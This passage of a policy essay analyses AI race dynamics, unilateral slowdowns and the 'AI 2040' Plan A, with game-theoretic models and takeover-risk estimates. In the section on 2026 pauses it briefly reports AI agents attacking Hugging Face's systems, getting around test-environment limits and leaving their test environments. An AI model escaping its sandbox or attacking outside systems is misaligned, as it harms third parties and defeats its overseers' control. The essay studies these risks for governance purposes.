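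Suppose both firms are at the threshold and are considering slowing from full speed to *g*, which would keep them safe. If both slow, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because it progresses more slowly but also loses less to its rival. If only one slows, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the danger of racing, which they summarise as a single rate of disaster.

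- If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms cannot keep up a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is between the two costs, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a race at full speed is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while.

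In one example, the two costs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. If the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 per unit of current profit when both pace and about 0.34 when both race. However, a leader that slows while its rival races throughout gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

The middle case is like Regan's two buttons, in that both firms prefer to slow together but neither wants to slow alone. A careful firm can help if its slowdown changes what its rival expects. If the rival keeps racing, a slowdown by the leader reduces risk only until the rival catches up, because the risk depends on whichever firm is more advanced. If the firms are already level, one firm's pause removes no risk unless the other pauses too.

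Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that hide their newest models until release. The longer a firm can hide a model, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival notices, so hiding makes a slowdown harder to sustain. A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators. Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful because their teams could use it only to decide how much to gamble, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish cheating.

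Firms that care about a disaster only because it ends their profits would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the public. Other actors may find it harder. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, and they dismantle safeguards when they see coming second as an unlimited loss. One careful actor would not make a rival like that slow down. Companies competing for customers probably don't fear losing that much, but governments that expect each other to use superintelligence against them might.

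### Eight months ahead

A developer with a lead can be careful for a while without persuading anyone. Suppose a company is twelve months away from a dangerous level of capability and its nearest rival, which never slows down, is twenty months away. This eight-month lead is within the range Greenblatt assumed for the leading company in his Plan C. The company can stop improving its models and work on safety for up to eight months, and still reach that level no later than its rival.

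Now suppose that the rival reacts. If it slows by *m* months for every month that the leader pauses, the lead lasts for

8 / (1 − *m*) months

If the rival spends two weeks on safety for every month the leader does (*m* = 0.5), the lead lasts sixteen months, and if it matches the leader month for month, the lead never runs out. But the rival may speed up instead, by hiring the leader's impatient staff or by winning its customers and spending the revenue on more chips. If each month the leader pauses also brings the rival forward by an extra week (*m* = −0.25), the lead lasts about six and a half months.

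The leader also has to guess how far ahead it is. If it pauses for eight months and its real lead is five, its rival finishes three months before it does. A company that isn't sure of its lead would be wise to use only part of it, and to keep checking how large it is.

Extra time is more useful if the company uses it late. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the dangers that matter. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels, could greatly reduce the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing shortens the time developers have with AI at each level of capability, so those systems contribute less to safety research before the next ones replace them. An eight-month lead may therefore be very useful, but it is shorter than the slowdown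 Amodei hopes for.

Arriving first must also determine the outcome, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a careless rival might arrive a month later with a system that can still cause a disaster, and the leader's eight months would have made only one of the two systems safer. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a lead could also protect people from the rival's system, but only if the leader has time to get those defences working widely before the rival arrives.

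### Would a worse company take its place?

Companies without a comfortable lead also argue for staying at the frontier. In a June 2026 post quoted in BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". Amodei claims more generally that his "race to the top" leaves AI less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

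*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) starts from the same concern that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, but counts it among the dangers of racing. People on both sides can share this concern and still disagree about whether another company would replace one that left the race.

In the race model with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, three identical developers with no knowledge of capabilities face a 67 per cent chance of disaster.

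| What one of the three developers does | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Races like the others | 67% |
| Leaves, and a similar developer takes its place | 67% |
| Leaves, and nobody takes its place | 50% |
| Stays and takes full precautions | 50% |

If another developer would take the place of one that leaves, staying and being careful is much better than leaving. If nobody would, the two are about equally good, because the careful developer wins only about 4 per cent of the time and so hardly affects the race. Staying and racing like everyone else is never better than leaving.

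The replacement argument therefore holds only if another company would take the careful company's place and the two would really differ. The model leaves out other ways a careful company could help, such as publishing safety research or pressing for laws, which make up most of what Amodei has in mind. It also leaves out the harm a company does by attracting investment and talent to the field.

A company has an interest in concluding that something worse would replace it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

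Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the argument more directly. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026), he asked staff who care about safety to quit. He writes that each American company claims it must get there first because only it will use AI morally, but he thinks the evidence shows that none of them is ready to build AI safely. He is also unconvinced that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China.

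Bengio grants that staff have good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wants people to bring their skills to organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

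Bengio addresses his advice to individuals, and replacement works differently for them. If a company could easily hire another safety researcher just as good, it would lose nothing when one left, and she could do something useful elsewhere. Someone who is hard to replace has a more difficult choice. Her departure makes the company's models more dangerous if her work was making them safer, but it slows the company down if her work mainly helped it release models sooner. His call is persuasive for people whose work mainly speeds up releases, but he gives less reason to think that most safety researchers are in that position.

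Bengio's advice also has a selection problem. If only the staff who worry about safety leave, those who remain will worry less on average. For his advice to work, the loss of talent or the publicity would have to slow the companies enough to make up for that.

He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen anyway. Each may have been right that quitting alone would change little, but together they help keep the race going, as do companies that treat one another's racing as a given.

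### A petition and two pauses

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about how companies respond to one another. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. It later reached 1,386 signatures.

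In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in similar terms.

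This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which firms would slow down together if each could be sure the others would too, and better tools for checking would help them do it. But it is weak evidence that the companies are in that position, because even a company that intended to race whatever happened could have endorsed the statement at little risk.

OpenAI has slowed down alone twice, both times in response to accidents. In July, its AI agents attacked the systems of the startup Hugging Face. On 18 August, the company announced that it was pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety, and *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that other training continued.

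The later pause was broader. On 25 September OpenAI said that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models, after an agent got around the limits of its test environment five days earlier. It promised to resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running, and that the company would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. In November, OpenAI said the pause had lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

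Beijing Business Today also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic took these steps after its own models had left their test environments, so it might have done the same even if OpenAI had carried on.

The American government did not respond as Plan A's government would. That week President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China as a reason. Kokotajlo had expected the leading country to be the less willing one.

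We can learn very little from these pauses about what rivals would do during a long one. Eleven days is less than five per cent of an eight-month lead, and a competitor would hardly have had time to change its training plans. OpenAI's customers had no reason to leave, since its products still worked. The company was repairing its safeguards and did not offer to stay paused if others joined, so rivals had no proposal to accept or refuse. If Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer had meant to take advantage, outsiders would probably not have seen it.

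A more informative test would last months and place evaluators inside several companies to compare each company's training plans before and after a rival slowed down. Without these evaluators, outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had sped up or carried on as planned until its next model appeared.

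## Can one actor's good conduct be assumed without changing everything else?

In a mathematical model of a race, the modeller can make one team careful and hold everything else fixed. But a real government becomes careful for a reason, such as a frightening accident or an angry electorate, and that reason may also change how its rivals behave. A planner who idealizes one actor and treats the rest realistically therefore has to check that the two assumptions are consistent.

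### Goodman's match

Philosophers found this problem in everyday statements about what would have happened. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the example of a match that nobody struck. We say it would have lit if struck, relying on other facts, such as that the match was dry and there was enough oxygen. But it is also a fact that the match did not light. If we hold that fact fixed instead of the dryness, we can argue that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry.

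Goodman's solution was to hold a fact fixed only if it is "cotenable" with the assumption, meaning it would still be true if the assumption were. If we assume that a dry match had been struck, we can still hold that it was dry, because striking a match doesn't make it wet, but we can't still hold that it didn't light. Goodman admitted that his solution was circular, since working out which facts would still be true means answering another question about what would have happened. People usually know enough about matches to answer that question, but they know much less about presidents.

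Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin turned the idea into practical tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), a book they edited for scholars who ask how history might have gone differently. Such a scholar should state exactly what changes, what follows from it, and the principles that connect the two. The principles must be cotenable with the change, and they should fit accepted theories and statistics and have consequences that can be checked against other evidence. The change should rewrite as little well-established history as possible.

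In one chapter, Yuen Foong Khong considers whether Britain could have confronted Hitler in the 1930s. Neville Chamberlain believed in appeasement, so the easiest way to imagine a firmer Britain is to give it another prime minister, perhaps Winston Churchill. But a Britain that had chosen Churchill by 1938 would probably have been more frightened and better armed, and Hitler would have noticed these differences.

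In *Logic and Society* (1978), Jon Elster pointed out a further danger, that a theory good enough to show what would follow from a change may also show that the change could not have happened. Plan A comes close to this. It relies on China accepting a deal because the country that is behind has more reason to want one. The same reasoning implies that the United States, which is ahead, will not offer one. Washington can be exempted from this prediction because Plan A is advice to Washington, but something still has to make Washington an exception without also changing China.

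### A president proposes a deal in 2029

The scenario leaves open who wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that whoever wins carries out the policy they argued for in the debates. This assumes more than a president keeping a promise, which does sometimes happen. A candidate also needs a reason to argue for a deal, and voters need a reason to agree. The likely effects on everyone else depend on those reasons.

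| Why the president makes the offer | China | AI companies | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents frighten both countries | Becomes more willing | Find it harder to object | Supports a slowdown |
| China closes the gap | Becomes less willing, since it no longer needs a tie | Ask for help to win | May prefer to race |
| Americans lose jobs and blame AI | May wait for the United States to slow down anyway | Resist | Demands rules at home, with or without China |
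| The president is unusually far-sighted | Stays as it was | Resist | Needs persuading |

Accidents fit the scenario best, since they push both governments the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's description of it, a series of shocks convinces Washington that it is losing control. Adding a far-sighted president would change the scenario least, but would leave all the obstacles in place.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, who wrote *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China will feel that it is losing. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. The blogger thinks it would be surprising for a "rising and confident power" to conclude within a few years that only an extraordinarily invasive agreement can save it. One of the scenario's authors conceded in reply that if China caught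 up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that China would consent would be much weaker. He added, correctly, that Washington would then be more likely to want a deal, but the plan needs both governments to want one at the same time.

A credible promise would also affect what others do before 2029. Companies that expected a freeze after the election would have a reason to train their largest models beforehand, and Beijing could hold out for better terms from a president who had campaigned on reaching an agreement.

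### Governments have parts

A president can also choose well without the rest of the country doing so. *AI 2040 Plan A* expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly and to find arguments for whatever lets them keep accumulating power. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a sympathetic guide, notes that the paper doesn't pursue this problem because it assumes that the United States acts well. The guide's writer considers that assumption fair in a positive vision, but wonders how anyone would get and keep the political will in reality.

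Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as one executive machine. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and states influence energy and construction. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. He also thinks governments are competent at particular tasks and have no general reserve of competence to release when frightened. China is good at directing industry and bad at independent auditing, and the United States is roughly the reverse. In his view, Plan A credits each country with the other's strengths.

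Political scientists have warned against treating a government as a single decision-maker since Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet units laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. A single decision-maker intent on secrecy would not have done that, but large organisations follow routines. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* similarly argues that the treaty proposed in *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work.

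Kokotajlo's main regret about the scenario is that almost nothing important happens until the two countries make their deal. He told Lawfare that he would now put serious domestic regulation first. He thinks that many Americans want rules whatever China does, and that China is more likely to join a regime that already exists. He said that acting alone and hoping China would follow was "not even on this table of options" in the scenario's flowchart.

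His revised order does better on the tests. It changes more of history, but each change is smaller and has a cause inside the United States. By 2029 the president would have laws to enforce and officials with experience inspecting data centres, and companies would have begun to adapt. The effect on China is less certain. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising the 80,000 Hours interview). But slowing down first would also give Beijing part of what the deal offers, a weaker American push towards superintelligence, before China had admitted any inspectors.

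### The elections of 2032 and 2036

A scholar who follows Tetlock and Belkin changes one thing and then lets events run. A scenario that also made voters choose well in 2032 and 2036 would make three changes. Alexander suggests that trusted AI advisers will improve political judgement, which would make the two later changes unnecessary, but the advisers would have to be reliable and widely trusted by November 2032, less than four years after the president takes office.

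Some agreements outlast the people who sign them. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which Astral Codex Ten uses as a precedent, lasted for decades. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. But START set fixed limits, which a new president could honour by leaving existing arrangements in place. Plan A has a moving ceiling on AI capabilities and new research to judge every year, so each administration would have to keep making good decisions.

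The first of these elections falls in the scenario's 2032, when the United States is allowed no more than 80 million robots and a permit for one costs about $200,000. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, warns that the parties might split over the limit, with Democrats wanting a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main deal and settle that issue a year or two later. The review also argues that the deal will become more stable once AI can detect when people are lying, since a government that planned to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. But in the scenario, lie detectors don't become reliable until 2037, after both elections.

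If the deal did survive, China would change. In 2029 its leaders can reasonably expect Washington to walk away, as it did from the Iran nuclear agreement. By 2037 they would have seen the inspectors stay through two elections, and realistic leaders would learn from that. They might relax and cooperate more, or they might conclude that Americans valued the deal too much to end it over small violations. The China of 2029 therefore cannot simply be carried forward into the later chapters.

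### Who decides inside the Consortium?

The idealization covers only the United States, so it cannot explain why a group of governments decides wisely. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, it credited the delay of superintelligence to "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". The scenario therefore also requires China to act well, which counts as a prediction under Kokotajlo's rule for reading the scenario.

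In the scenario, the Consortium keeps AIs that are good at AI research away from the public, extends inspections to robots and pauses development in 2035. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn finds no procedure that would lead the Consortium to these decisions. Countries ban a training method when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. Agreements normally limit what the parties can settle by force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for tariffs. Here the parties have no option between shouting at each other and destroying each other's data centres, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

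1a3orn doesn't think the authors merely forgot to add a procedure, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. 1a3orn also traces the omission to a habit of treating an institution as a point mass, an idealized object with mass but no parts. The authors distrust the incentives of competing companies but have no guarantee that those inside an intergovernmental body would be better.

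An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The team would gladly adopt a better design, and believes that transparency with case-by-case bargaining is already a large improvement on the present. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from joining at all, because an official in Beijing or Washington would be weighing a vague danger from AI against the definite danger that the country's greatest rival could cripple its economy.

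1a3orn's objection is stronger as a point about adoption than about results. Procedures don't guarantee good conduct, even at the WTO, whose appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States and China would also have trouble agreeing on where to put a procedure. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of the American research centre Sandia National Laboratories, finds that their policy statements disagree about the role of bodies such as the United Nations.

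In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo instead compares the deal to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither trusted the other, and Soviet agents were spying on the American atomic bomb project, but hundreds of officials stayed in constant contact because they had a war to win. He expects Plan A to look more like that than like a treaty that governments sign before going home. The comparison explains how rivals can cooperate without detailed rules. But the allies agreed on who the enemy was, and their alliance broke down soon after they won. AI regulators would often argue over whether there was a danger at all.

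A wise United States might make up for some of the wisdom that other actors lack. In 2031, the president and Xi argue by phone over a Chinese design for AI that keeps learning while it works. The Americans object to the design and get their way by accepting the same ban themselves. If the Chinese had been the worried side, an idealized America would have listened. But the Americans succeed partly because they have so much bargaining power, and the deal reduces that power by helping other countries catch up, so their influence would be weakest in the late 2030s, when the decisions matter most.

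### Does planning for a hostile rival help to create one?

Ngo found it hard to tell the scenario's forecasts from its recommendations, and he also thinks its emphasis on a race with China does harm. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble in both the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that AI companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and Chinese leaders fear losing control of their population. Ngo thinks these worries will make both governments cautious, and that writers who present racing as the default make trust look naive. He compares these writers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who by Ngo's account favoured a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's reasoning seemed to make war unavoidable, yet the two countries avoided it.

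This is also an objection about cotenability. The document holds Chinese suspicion roughly constant while changing American behaviour, but American behaviour is one cause of that suspicion. The document could also affect Chinese suspicion itself, if it persuades officials in Washington to treat China as an opponent who will cheat whenever it can.

Ngo, as Kokotajlo understands him, would rather reject the premise of a race, since nobody wins a race that ends with humans losing control of AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that", but explained that his team write about the race because people in Washington already think in those terms, and the team want to offer them a way out. Larsen gives the same defence, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that most readers would dismiss a scenario in which the United States and China trusted each other. Mowshowitz also quotes a critic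 with the opposite complaint, that the team do not take American hostility to China seriously enough.

Another defence is that verification has to work against a government that cheats, just as a bank builds its vault for robbers although most customers are honest. Inspections can therefore be designed for a hostile China without predicting that China will be hostile. Ngo's objection applies less to the inspections than to the story around them, in which hostility is normal and domestic politics hardly matters. Kokotajlo's revised order would answer much of the objection, because a law that Americans pass for their own reasons does not depend on having an enemy.

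### Exchanging the roles

Suppose Chinese leaders choose well from 2029 and Americans behave as they realistically would. Beijing offers to slow down, publish its research and admit American inspectors. The table compares what would probably happen to each part of the plan.

| Part of the plan | The United States chooses well | China chooses well |
|---|---|---|
| The offer | China accepts because it is behind | The United States refuses because it is ahead |
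| Slowing down | Slows both countries, if Chinese developers build on American work | Hardly slows the United States |
| Publishing research | Spreads the leading methods | Spreads methods that are mostly behind the leaders' |
| Inspections | Both countries admit inspectors | Only China does |
| Power to disable each other's data centres | Both countries accept it | The United States keeps its data centres out of reach |
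| American laws for American companies | Possible before a deal | Possible, if voters want them for domestic reasons |
| Sharing information about accidents | Continues | Continues |

Assuming good conduct from China adds almost nothing to Plan A, because the authors already expect an ordinary Chinese government to accept it. Nearly all of the plan's optimism is about American choices. Readers who find the scenario's China too cooperative may be right, but the plan would still fail even if China acted perfectly.

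Chinese leaders could still use good conduct to change the argument in Washington. If American inspectors had seen that Chinese data centres had slowed down, companies could no longer say that they had to hurry because of China. But an American government that cared mainly about staying ahead would feel safer and have less reason to sign. If a reluctant United States did sign, the analysis would have to cover the risk of a secret American project as carefully as it covers the risk of a Chinese one. Its estimate that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage might not hold for the United States, which has the most chips.

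### What the asymmetry is for

The AI Futures Project treats the two governments differently because it is writing for Washington. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, says it kept its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off "fancy Washington policymakers". An adviser to Beijing could write an equally legitimate plan with the roles reversed, though it would probably contain much less of Plan A.

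Other writers avoid choosing sides. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement to halt dangerous AI development under a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. Friedman asks less of both countries and would begin with narrow, reversible steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres, backed by domestic laws that can outlast a change of leader. Ordinary governments might take these steps, but the steps would slow the race much less than Plan A would.

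Idealizing one side also makes it hard to tell whether any bargain would be acceptable to both. One critic Mowshowitz quotes thinks China might agree to equality in AI, but never to a deal that kept it behind. Another says the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, Mowshowitz says, even a maximally wise American government could not get an agreement without receiving much else in return. The limit on robots raises the same problem, since *Plan A by AI 2040* finds no obvious way to divide it. A per-capita limit would cut into China's present lead, while the United States would object to one based on each country's current number of robots.

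Friedman observes that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the hardest to win support for in Washington. The scenario assumes that the American government has already decided to follow the recommended policy, so nobody has to win that support. It devotes considerable effort to explaining why China would agree, but does not have to establish how much the United States could offer before an ordinary Senate would reject the deal.

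## How much should a plan's low probability count against it?

The AI Futures Project does not expect the American government to adopt Plan A. Five of the plan's six authors have estimated the chance, at between 3 and 15 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought on first reading that the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the obvious conclusion was that the problem is very hard and that this is the best plan so far.

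A critic who calls a plan unlikely may mean that nobody will try it or that it would fail if tried. Someone deciding whether to campaign for Plan A also has to ask how much her campaign would change the chance that a government tries it.

Any detailed story is improbable, including the one in *AI 2040*. Mowshowitz points out that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. The odds in *AI 2040* are for the general plan, a verified slowdown with open research, which could happen without the story's data centres in Mongolia.

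### Success given an attempt

Philosophers who study feasibility often set aside whether anyone will try. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood hold that an action is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if she tried. Most adults can feasibly learn to swim, including those who never will. Someone who has never flown a plane cannot feasibly land an airliner in fog, however hard she tries.

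Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith adapted this idea to politics in *Political Feasibility* (2012). Some constraints, such as the laws of physics, rule an outcome out. Others, such as institutions and culture, only make success less likely, and people can loosen them over time. Feasibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how likely people are to bring an outcome about if they try. Letting Chinese inspectors into Virginia is physically possible, but a treaty allowing it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. That is a constraint of the second kind, since an election can change how the Senate votes.

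This account has trouble with people who cannot bring themselves to try. Suppose a woman is so afraid of spiders that she cannot make herself reach for the one on her desk. She would succeed if she tried to pick it up, so the account implies that this is feasible for her, which seems wrong. But if we excuse everyone who can't bring themselves to try, we also excuse Estlund's Bill, who says he is too selfish to take out his rubbish. Zofia Stemplowska, in *Feasibility* (2016), suggests roughly that we ask whether some incentive would get the person to act. Bill would carry his bag to the kerb for a hundred dollars, while the woman might not touch the spider for any sum. A president who refuses inspectors to avoid losing the next election is more like Bill, because enough public alarm would change her mind.

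It is also unclear what counts as a government trying. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a president proposes Plan A's deal, and a 30 per cent chance that the Senate and Beijing accept if she does, so the deal has a 9 per cent chance of happening. If only the president has to try, the plan's feasibility is 30 per cent, and the rest of its improbability comes from her reluctance. If the whole government has to try, a Senate that votes no has not tried, and the plan may be much more feasible. A campaigner doesn't have to settle this, because raising either figure from 30 to 40 per cent would add three percentage points to the chance of a deal. She should work on whichever is easier to raise.

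### Lifland's and Greenblatt's estimates

Eli Lifland compared the plans in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to the scenario. The table gives his estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds the five authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
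| B, sabotage of China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, leading company slows | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The first two columns give Lifland's medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan, assuming that someone attempts it from early 2029. As with his estimates of how long each plan would take, he doesn't trust the exact figures, only the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Plan S, the shutdown, doesn't have its own row. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely, though Lifland gives it 25 per cent and Thomas Larsen 50.

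Ryan Greenblatt had published comparable figures for his own set of plans nine months earlier, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Charbel Raphael multiplied the risk under each plan by the chance of ending up in it.

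| Greenblatt's plan | Chance of this scenario | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15% |

Plans D and E account for more than four fifths of the total risk. Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which means improving outcomes in worlds where governments don't act. By July 2026 he had co-authored *AI 2040*, and he still says Plan A isn't likely.

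### What a campaign would add

We can estimate what a campaign achieves by multiplying the probability it moves from one plan to another by the difference between the plans' chances of avoiding a takeover. The calculation doesn't include how likely either plan was without the campaign. On Lifland's figures, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 25 per cent under Plan D and 72 per cent under Plan A, so moving one percentage point of probability from D to A raises the overall chance by 0.47 points. Moving a point from D to C raises it by only 0.15. Campaigning for A is therefore better as long as it moves at least about a third as much probability as campaigning for C would.

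The result depends heavily on whose estimates we use. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at only 10 per cent, while Greenblatt puts it at 55 per cent. For Plan C, their estimates are about 30 and about 80 per cent respectively. Hamamoto gives the authors' individual estimates for Plan A only as a range, 70 to 81 per cent, so some entries below are also ranges.

| Whose estimates | Points of safety from moving one point, D to A | Points of safety from moving one point, D to C | Probability a campaign for A must move, relative to one for C |
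|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 0.47 | 0.15 | 32% |
| Kokotajlo | 0.60–0.71 | 0.20 | 28–33% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 plans | 0.38 | 0.25 | 66% |
| Greenblatt, *AI 2040* plans | 0.15–0.26 | 0.25 | at least 96% |

By Greenblatt's recent figures, Plan A is barely safer than Plan C, if at all. His 2025 figure for Plan A was much more favourable, probably because it assumed governments already had the will for a ten-year slowdown, while the newer figures allow for attempts that go badly. The authors' estimates differ much less on how safe Plan A is than on how dangerous the alternatives are. Anyone who thinks a leading company could handle the problem with a few extra months has little reason to campaign for a treaty with China.

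A low starting probability can still count against a plan if it is a sign that the plan will be hard to promote. Suppose any campaign raises its plan's probability by a tenth of its starting value. From the midpoints of the authors' ranges, Plan A would rise from 9 to 9.9 per cent and Plan C from 15 to 16.5. On Lifland's safety figures, the campaign for A adds 0.42 points of safety and the campaign for C adds 0.23. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, Plan A rises from 5 to 5.5 per cent, adding 0.19 points, and Plan C rises from 25 to 27.5, adding 0.63. His advice to concentrate on Plans C and D therefore made sense on his own numbers.

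But a campaign doesn't always raise a plan's probability in proportion to what it was before. A plan that few officials have heard of may gain a lot from its first serious advocates, while one more advocate may add almost nothing to a plan that every company already claims to follow. An accident could also make an unlikely plan easy to promote for a few weeks. A forecaster's odds from a quiet month are a poor guide to how much a campaign would help.

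### What upsets the sum

A campaign may shift probability in ways its organisers did not intend. If every point gained for Plan A also moved a point from Plan C back to Plan D, by making all regulation look like surrender to Beijing, the net gain on Lifland's figures would fall from 0.47 to 0.32. The campaign would do net harm if it moved more than about three points from C to D for each point it gained for A. It might also make politicians afraid of China without convincing them to negotiate, which would make sabotage without a slowdown more likely. The AI Futures Project thinks that outcome combines the dangers of Plan D with more concentrated power and an earlier escalation.

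Public alarm can also lead to bad domestic policy. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports some preparation now, partly because a backlash against disruption from AI could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

Campaigning for Plan A can also have good side effects. If voters treat Plan A as a floor, as Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten, a candidate who would have offered nothing might offer domestic regulation instead. The campaign would then have moved probability from D to C+. Each point moved this way is worth 0.20, and checking only whether Plan A happened would miss that gain.

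Another problem is that Lifland's 72 per cent is for a typical attempt at Plan A, and a campaign may not bring about a typical attempt. A president who always wanted a deal would probably carry it out better than one who gave in to pressure after a close election. If a reluctant president's attempt had only a 45 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, moving a point of probability from D to A would add 0.20 points to the overall chance of avoiding one, instead of 0.47. To have the same effect as a campaign for C, a campaign for A would then have to move three quarters as much probability.

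The sum also treats the plans as separate, although they share many early steps. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the US begin with a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could then choose between two kinds of rule. One would require companies to spend, for instance, at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish. The other would stop them from using any model to automate AI research until about nine months after its training finished. The last and hardest step would be a limit on risk, which independent assessors inside the companies would estimate.

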